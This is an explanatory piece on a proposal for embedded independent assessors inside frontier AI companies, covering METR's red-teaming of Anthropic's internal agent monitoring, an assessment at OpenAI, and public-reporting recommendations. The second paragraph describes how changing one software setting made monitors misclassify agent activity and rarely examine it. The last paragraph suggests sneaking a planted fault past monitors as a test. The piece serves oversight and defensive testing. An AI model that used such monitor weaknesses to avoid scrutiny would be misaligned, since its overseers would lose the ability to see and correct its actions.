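A company that monitors its own agents may overlook flaws in its monitoring, and outsiders who only test a finished model cannot see those flaws. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for independent assessors who work inside the company with much the same access as its safety staff. Nuclear power and banking already have similar inspections.

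In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to find without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

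METR and the research organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Like the people they were assessing, they had more material than they could review themselves, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

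By September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to hosting embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details from the reports, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and serious concerns would go to its board. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may learn trade secrets, and that a voluntary scheme exposes participating companies to criticism that others avoid. Qualified assessors are also scarce.

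A small institute cannot host a permanent team, but it can give a scientist from another institute access to its logs for a few days. That person should choose which runs to read and try to get a harmless planted fault past the monitors.
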